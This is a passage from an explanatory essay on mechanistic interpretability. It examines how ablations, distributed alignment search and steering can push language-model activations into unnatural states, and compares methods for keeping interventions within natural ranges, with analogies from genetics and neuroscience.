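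The experiment also tests Makelov and colleagues' concern that a search for a good direction will find misleading ones. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways from the first three versions. On the gender task, those pathways supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100 percent of the cases where DAS succeeded. On GPT-2's verb task, where the natural signal is strong, they did so in at most about 7 percent. Liu and Chen also tried a version of DAS that could not use the direction it had found in the original model or the 32 directions in which natural activations varied most. It still changed 8 to 26 percent of the answers on the gender task, mostly through planted pathways. So when a hidden pathway is easier to use than the real mechanism, an automatic search will often find the hidden pathway, and a high success rate is then no evidence about the mechanism.

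### How common is the problem in ordinary models?

Planted pathways can't show how often natural ones occur, so Liu and Chen applied clamping to unmodified models and counted the successes that lost more than one typical natural lead. With standard interventions, these made up at most 0.8 percent in any GPT-2 or Pythia test, and there were none in Qwen. No model had any with full patches, which replace the whole activation at one word with the activation from a matched prompt. This is reassuring for counterfactual ablation, which uses the same kind of replacement.

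Restricted DAS in Qwen was the exception. When Liu and Chen barred the search from only one or four of the main directions, 49 of 154 and 47 of 155 successes on the verb task, respectively, depended on neurons outside their range (about 30 percent). On the gender task, the share was 12 to 14 percent. All these cases came from interventions on the last word at layer 20, and the restricted search rarely succeeded in Qwen. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because later layers may react to the clamping itself and make the dependence look greater than it was. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes of restricted DAS depended on such neurons when the search was barred from one main direction.

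The low figures include only the cases that clamping can detect. On the planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons or units left their range, but at most 2.6 percent when only the combination was unnatural. If ordinary models contain many pathways where only the combination is unnatural, we could learn little about them from a rate of 0.8 percent. Clamping also covers only MLP neurons at the last position in the prompt, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads.

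These results don't settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu either. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, but the disputed case was in the hidden activations of an MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that misleading directions are less likely in the residual stream. The experiment also didn't include zero or mean ablation, and zeroing can move an activation much further than a swap between matched prompts.

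### Flagging interventions by distance

Some software already warns researchers about unnatural states. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a toolkit for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. One of its tools calculates the Mahalanobis distance between a patched activation and natural ones and flags the patch if the distance is large. It then labels a flagged patch harmless if it has little effect on the score and pernicious if the effect is large.

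Liu and Chen's results suggest that this rule can fail in both directions. A patch that uses a hidden pathway may lie close to natural activations, in which case the tool never flags it. A patch that works through the model's own mechanism may require a large change to the activations and should have a large effect if it succeeds, so the tool could label it pernicious. Effect size therefore can't separate the two. The circuit that answered C only in certain contexts shows that a small effect doesn't prove a patch is harmless either. Nobody has run the planted-pathway test on reward models, so the tool's error rate is unknown.

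The distance between the ablated activations and the model's normal ones is still worth reporting, since a large distance is a reason to examine the intervention more closely. But a small distance isn't enough to rule out a problem, and a claim about the model's normal mechanism requires a test of what the later layers did.

To find out how common the problem is, researchers first need a test that reliably detects unnatural combinations of ordinary values. They could use planted pathways to develop one, then apply it to the interventions behind published findings, including zero and mean ablations, checking attention heads and MLP activations at every position.

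The Qwen candidates offer a more immediate test. Liu and Chen defined each neuron's natural range from the same templated prompts they used in the experiment, so a value outside that range may be common in other text. Researchers could search a large, varied collection of text for inputs that drive those neurons to similar values, in similar combinations, with the same effect on the answer. If they find such inputs, the model uses the pathway, but not on these prompts. If a thorough search finds none, the candidates would be much stronger evidence that ordinary models contain hidden pathways.

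## Defining the natural range and keeping interventions inside it

Whether a state counts as unnatural depends on what a researcher compares it with. Liu and Chen acknowledge that a separate set of natural inputs would be a stricter reference than their sentence templates. Other researchers use a billion tokens of web text, or the questions from a single task. An activation that a head often produces on French text is natural relative to web text, but not relative to a set of English maths problems.

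An ordinary pathway can look hidden if the reference set is so narrow that none of its prompts activate that pathway. With a broad reference set, a replacement value can count as natural even though the model never produces it in any context like the present one.

For an organism, the natural range depends on environment, diet and genetic strain. Hillenmeyer and colleagues showed in 2008 that many yeast gene deletions that look harmless in a rich growth medium matter under other conditions. Similarly, a gene that cultured human cells use to make a nutrient may look dispensable in a medium that supplies plenty of it, but not in one that resembles blood plasma.

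Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, describes a mutation that causes malignant hyperthermia, a reaction that includes fever and rigid muscles, but only under general anaesthesia. A study of carriers who had never had an operation would find nothing wrong with them. Likewise, an attention head that looks useless on one set of prompts may matter on another.

A doctor needs to know what the mutation does in an operating theatre, even though that is not a natural environment. The reference should therefore be the set of conditions the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, which may be broader than those that are easiest to test.

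### Ideal and biologically normal interventions

The philosopher James Woodward defines C as a cause of E, roughly, if at least one ideal intervention on C changes E. An ideal intervention directly changes only C. Zeroing an attention head comes close, because the researcher overwrites one output and all later changes follow from that. A morpholino with off-target effects does not, because it also acts directly on other genes.

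Woodward's definition doesn't limit how far C may move. In the toy model that writes 100 + s, setting the activation to 0 is as ideal as setting it to 99. Another philosopher, Marcel Weber, calls an intervention biologically normal if it stays within the changes that organisms undergo. An intervention can meet either standard without the other. Fasting is biologically normal, but it alters many things in the body at once. Partial repression of a gene may also be normal, if healthy animals sometimes make that little of the protein.

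The size of an intervention matters. For example, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance only until the spring breaks. Someone who pulls it past that point has still intervened only on the force, but learns little about the spring's stiffness. Bourrat distinguishes this kind of limit from the one in malignant hyperthermia, where the effect of the cause depends on the background conditions. An ablation can fail in both ways, because the replacement value may be too extreme and the prompts may leave out the conditions in which the component matters.

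The choice of range also affects measures of how much control a cause has over its effect. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, reviews a debate over whether DNA differs in kind from other causes of the RNA that a cell makes. Many different changes to a DNA sequence produce different RNA molecules, whereas changes to the enzyme that copies the DNA mostly slow or stop the process. One measure of this difference is how much setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect, which depends on the probability given to each setting. Bourrat treats all settings as equally likely, but a biologist interested in living cells might weight them by how often they occur. Researchers make a similar decision when they choose a reference distribution for an ablation.

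### Stimulating a circuit along its own patterns

Neurons in a circuit tend to fire in coordinated patterns, so a few numbers can often describe most of the activity of a hundred neurons. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, write the simplest version as

y(t) = C x(t) + d

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

Here y is the list of spike counts in a short interval, and x is the smaller set of numbers that summarises them. C converts x into firing, and d is the baseline. A describes how the circuit's state develops by itself, and B describes how it responds to u, the input from elsewhere. The circuit's manifold is the low-dimensional set of states it visits. A within-manifold perturbation moves x along the circuit's usual patterns, while an outside-manifold perturbation produces firing that the circuit would not naturally show.

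To make a within-manifold perturbation, a researcher records natural activity, estimates C, chooses a change Δx, and tries to change the neurons' firing by CΔx. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together. Adding two spikes to the first neuron alone is a change of (2, 0), which is the sum of (1, 1), which follows the natural pattern, and (1, −1), which breaks it. If the neurons normally alternate, the researcher has to excite one while inhibiting the other to follow the natural pattern.

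Shenoy and Kao consider within-manifold perturbations difficult because they generally require exciting and inhibiting individual neurons with millisecond precision. They cite experiments from 2019 in which researchers used holographic light patterns to reactivate groups of cortical neurons and control visually guided behaviour. They class most optogenetic and electrical stimulation as outside-manifold because it doesn't follow the circuit's natural patterns.

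Precise targeting alone doesn't keep an intervention inside the natural range. In *Spatiotemporally precise optogenetic activation of sensory neurons in freely walking Drosophila*, DeAngelis, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2020) projected brief, random patterns of light onto walking flies and worked out afterwards which body parts the light had hit. When the light activated touch neurons on one leg, the fly turned away from that side. The method controls where and when the neurons fire, but it doesn't reproduce a recorded pattern of natural activity.

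Methods of disrupting a circuit may also differ in how far they move it from its usual states. According to Shenoy and Kao, cooling a brain area appears to slow its activity along the usual path, whereas a lesion permanently removes neurons and may change the manifold itself. Cooling may therefore be better for disturbing an area without creating wholly new patterns of activity.

### Artificial running in the mouse visual cortex

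A circuit's own connections may also keep its activity within familiar patterns when the input is artificial. Fermino de Oliveira, Kim and colleagues tested this in mouse primary visual cortex in *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* (2026). They recorded an average of 160 units per session, first in sleeping mice and then in awake ones that could run and look at pictures.

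The team used non-REM sleep to define the circuit's own patterns, because a sleeping animal is neither moving nor seeing. They found the main patterns in one part of the sleep data and measured how strongly each appeared in the rest. For comparison, they shuffled neuron identities 10,000 times. They called patterns stronger than chance on-manifold, patterns weaker than chance off-manifold, and the rest unstructured.

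They then played back recordings of the mice's running speed as pulses of light to the motor cortex or the touch cortex on the opposite side of the brain. Neither area projects directly to the visual cortex they were recording from. The visual cortex responded mainly with on-manifold patterns, which overlapped with its response to real running. But decoders trained on the responses to light predicted real running speed no better than chance. The artificial input seems to have produced different activity within the same set of patterns. The evidence comes from six sessions and is clearer for the touch cortex than for the motor cortex.

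Stimulation can produce within-manifold activity even when it wasn't designed to, but a response made of familiar patterns may still not match the response to any natural event. A similar problem arises in artificial neural networks when each neuron stays in its natural range but the combination of activations is new.

The study also shows why choosing a reference is difficult. When awake mice looked at natural scenes, their visual cortex carried information about the scenes in both on-manifold and off-manifold patterns. Running interfered least with the information in the off-manifold patterns. These patterns are suppressed in sleep, but they are a normal part of seeing. Researchers who limited their stimulation to the manifold found in sleep would leave out some of the activity that the visual cortex uses for vision.

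### Pulling an activation back towards natural ones

In a network, a researcher can set every number in an activation exactly. The hard part is knowing which combinations are natural. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a second network to learn this from a billion activations that Llama models produced on web text. It is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, it receives mixtures of a real activation z₀ and random noise ε,

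z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction that leads from the real activation to the noise. Following this direction backwards in small steps turns noise into a realistic activation.

To correct an altered activation, Luo and colleagues rescale it, mix it with an equal share of noise, and have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs the unnatural details, and the model replaces them with more typical ones. Adding more noise allows a stronger correction but also erases more of the original.

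Luo and colleagues tested the method on steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to an activation to make the model express a concept. Strong steering often makes the text incoherent. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, and another language model scored the results. At the same level of fluency, text generated with the corrected activations expressed the intended concept more strongly. The method also helped when they steered the model towards three personality traits.

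They did not try the correction on ablations, but the 100 + s model shows what a perfect version would do. Zero is far below the model's natural activations of 99 and 101, so the correction would move it to 99 on every input. This would switch off the hidden unit that responds to values below 50, and the mean squared error would fall from 2402 to 2. But the model's output would still be computed as if s were always −1, so the false signal would remain. The mean of 100 lies halfway between the natural values, so the added noise would send it to 99 or 101 at random. This would turn mean ablation into resample ablation and raise the error from 1 to 2.

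A correction could also undo an ablation and make the deleted component look unimportant. If the residual stream contains two copies of the same information and a researcher deletes one, the diffusion model may use the other to restore it, because the copies always agree in natural activations.

The method takes a fair amount of computation. Training took up to 5.6 days on one A100 graphics processor, and the largest diffusion model for the 1-billion-parameter Llama had 3.3 billion parameters. The method also introduces some error. Running unaltered activations from the larger Llama through the process raised that model's prediction loss by 0.051, though a comparable sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.198. A researcher who corrects an ablated run should therefore compare it with a corrected normal run, so that damage from the correction isn't mistaken for damage from the ablation.

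Luo and colleagues mostly worked with one layer and treated each token separately, so a corrected activation may be ordinary by itself and still not fit the rest of the text. Liu and Chen point out that the method checks the altered activation but not what later layers do with it. This matters because, in their tests, closeness to natural activations was a poor guide to the mechanism.

### Following the curve of natural activations

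When researchers already know which variable they want to change, they can map its natural values directly. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this for questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They collected activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and averaged them across questions with the same correct answer. The seven averages lay roughly on a loop, with the days in order, and they fitted a smooth curve through them.

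Ordinary steering from Monday to Thursday moves the activation in a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the loop. The team instead moved it along the curve, through Tuesday and Wednesday. They tried 50 points on each path and recorded the model's answers. Probability shifted steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. In some of the team's tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any single correct option near the middle of the straight line. Mean ablation would also put the activation inside the loop.

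To measure how natural the answers were, the team fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. The table gives the total distance from that curve along each path, so lower values mean more natural answers.

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, following the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones. The team also ran the reverse test, searching for activations that would make the outputs change naturally. The resulting paths bent towards the curve of natural activations, although the match was weaker for ages than for the other tasks. This makes it less likely that the curve is just a convenient way to draw the data.

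The method requires a label for every prompt, and the researcher must decide in advance whether the curve closes into a loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid both requirements. It trains an encoder, a network that converts activations into a simpler set of coordinates, so that two activations end up close together if they lead to similar answers. The researcher still has to supply a list of possible answers, such as the seven days. The method reached the intended answer on all four tasks. Its paths were more natural than the alternatives for days and months, but less natural for letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

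Oozeer and colleagues also doubt that we should speak of a true manifold. Their data for each task consist of a few hundred facts, each phrased in about 21 ways, so any smooth curve or surface is an approximation that fills the gaps between clusters. An intervention that stays on the curve can still land between two days, at a point the model might never produce.

The approach works better for changing a value than for removing it, because no point on the loop represents "no day". To ablate the day while staying on the loop, a researcher has to insert another day, which gives the model false information. Averaging the effects over all seven days would avoid favouring any one of them, but each run would still use a specific day.

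### Training the intervention to stay natural

Some interventions are found by a search. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, may select a hidden pathway if nothing penalises it. To discourage this, researchers can add a penalty for unnatural states to the loss that the search minimises.

Grant and colleagues use a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a swap should leave the model with a plural subject and a past-tense verb. They collect natural activations from inputs that have both properties and average them to get a target, h*. If ĥ is the activation after the swap, the penalty is

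½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term grows as ĥ moves away from the target, and the second lowers the penalty when ĥ points in the same direction as the target. The full loss is the usual DAS loss plus the penalty multiplied by a chosen weight.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalty weights brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and success rates were above 99 percent with and without it. Directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes not used in the search.

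The penalty requires labeled natural examples with the desired combination of properties. Its target is an average, so it can itself be unnatural, like the point halfway between the two A states in the small A and B circuit. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it.

Liu and Chen apply their penalty further downstream, at the later MLP layers. For each layer, they find the main directions in which activations vary on natural inputs with the intended answer, and penalise DAS in proportion to how much of the layer's activity lies outside those directions. They test this on GPT-2 Small's gender task with planted pathways, using both ordinary DAS and the restricted version that cannot use the main natural directions. The table shows how often each search succeeded and, in brackets, the share of successes in which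 planted pathways supplied most of the decision.

| Search and planted pathway | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, direct to the output | 98% (98.5%) | 87% (4.5%) |
| DAS, through one neuron | 94% (100%) | 88% (4.7%) |
| DAS, through 64 neurons | 96% (100%) | 89% (4.5%) |
| Restricted DAS, direct to the output | 52.5% (100%) | 41% (100%) |
| Restricted DAS, through one neuron | 66% (100%) | 17% (100%) |
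| Restricted DAS, through 64 neurons | 34.5% (100%) | 30% (92.3%) |

With the penalty, ordinary DAS used the model's own mechanism almost every time, though its success rate fell by 6 to 11 points. The penalty was much less useful for restricted DAS, which succeeded less often and still relied on planted pathways for nearly all its remaining successes. The penalty can therefore steer a search towards a genuine mechanism if one is available, but a successful search doesn't prove that the mechanism it found is genuine.

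The experiment covered only GPT-2 Small, with interventions at one layer. It also provides little evidence about pathways in which each neuron stays within its natural range. Even without the penalty, DAS didn't rely on such pathways in this test, so the penalty had nothing to correct.

### Variables that always occur together

An intervention that stays within natural states can't separate two variables that never vary independently. Suppose a network contains two signals, s₁ and s₂, which are always both +1 or both −1, and a later unit computes

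output = a s₁ + b s₂, with a + b = 1

On natural inputs, the output equals the shared value whatever a and b are. To find out which signal the unit uses, a researcher must give the two signals different values. Setting s₁ to +1 and s₂ to −1 gives an output of a − b, which is 1 if the unit uses only s₁ and 0 if it uses both equally. Neuroscientists have a similar reason to leave the natural range. Shenoy and Kao note that outside-manifold perturbations may reveal how a circuit behaves in directions unexplored in earlier experiments.

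But the disagreement can also activate a pathway that is inactive when the signals agree. Suppose the network has another unit that adds max(0, |s₁ − s₂| − 1) to the output. This unit adds 0 whenever the signals agree, and 1 when one is +1 and the other is −1. If a and b are both 0.5, the output in the second case is 1 instead of 0, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that only s₁ matters.

The best solution is often to look for a wider range of natural inputs. In "The keys are", the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a model could use either to choose "are". In one of Liu and Chen's prompts, "The keys near the cabinet", the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. This prompt is ordinary English, and it separates the two explanations without creating an unnatural activation.

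If no natural input separates the variables, both explanations predict the same answers on natural inputs, so someone who only wants to predict the model's normal answers may not need to separate them. The difference matters to someone who plans to edit the model or use it on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers can also require each variable to be natural on its own while allowing new combinations. The second version of Grant and colleagues' penalty does this by comparing the part of the activation that encodes each variable with natural examples of that variable's value. It doesn't need examples of the whole combination, but it can't detect a pathway that only the combination activates.

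Checking later layers doesn't fully solve this problem. If the unit uses only s₁, making the signals disagree gives an output of 1, a natural value. If the unit uses both signals equally and there is no hidden pathway, the output is 0, which never occurs naturally. A test that rejects unnatural downstream values would therefore reject the intervention that correctly shows that both signals matter.

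A smaller disagreement between the signals can help. Lowering s₂ from 1 to 0.9 reduces the output by 0.1b, which is enough to calculate b, and the hidden unit stays inactive because the signals differ by less than 1. This works only if the unit responds gradually to s₂. If it responds only to the sign of s₂, the small change has no effect and the researcher has to reverse the signal completely.
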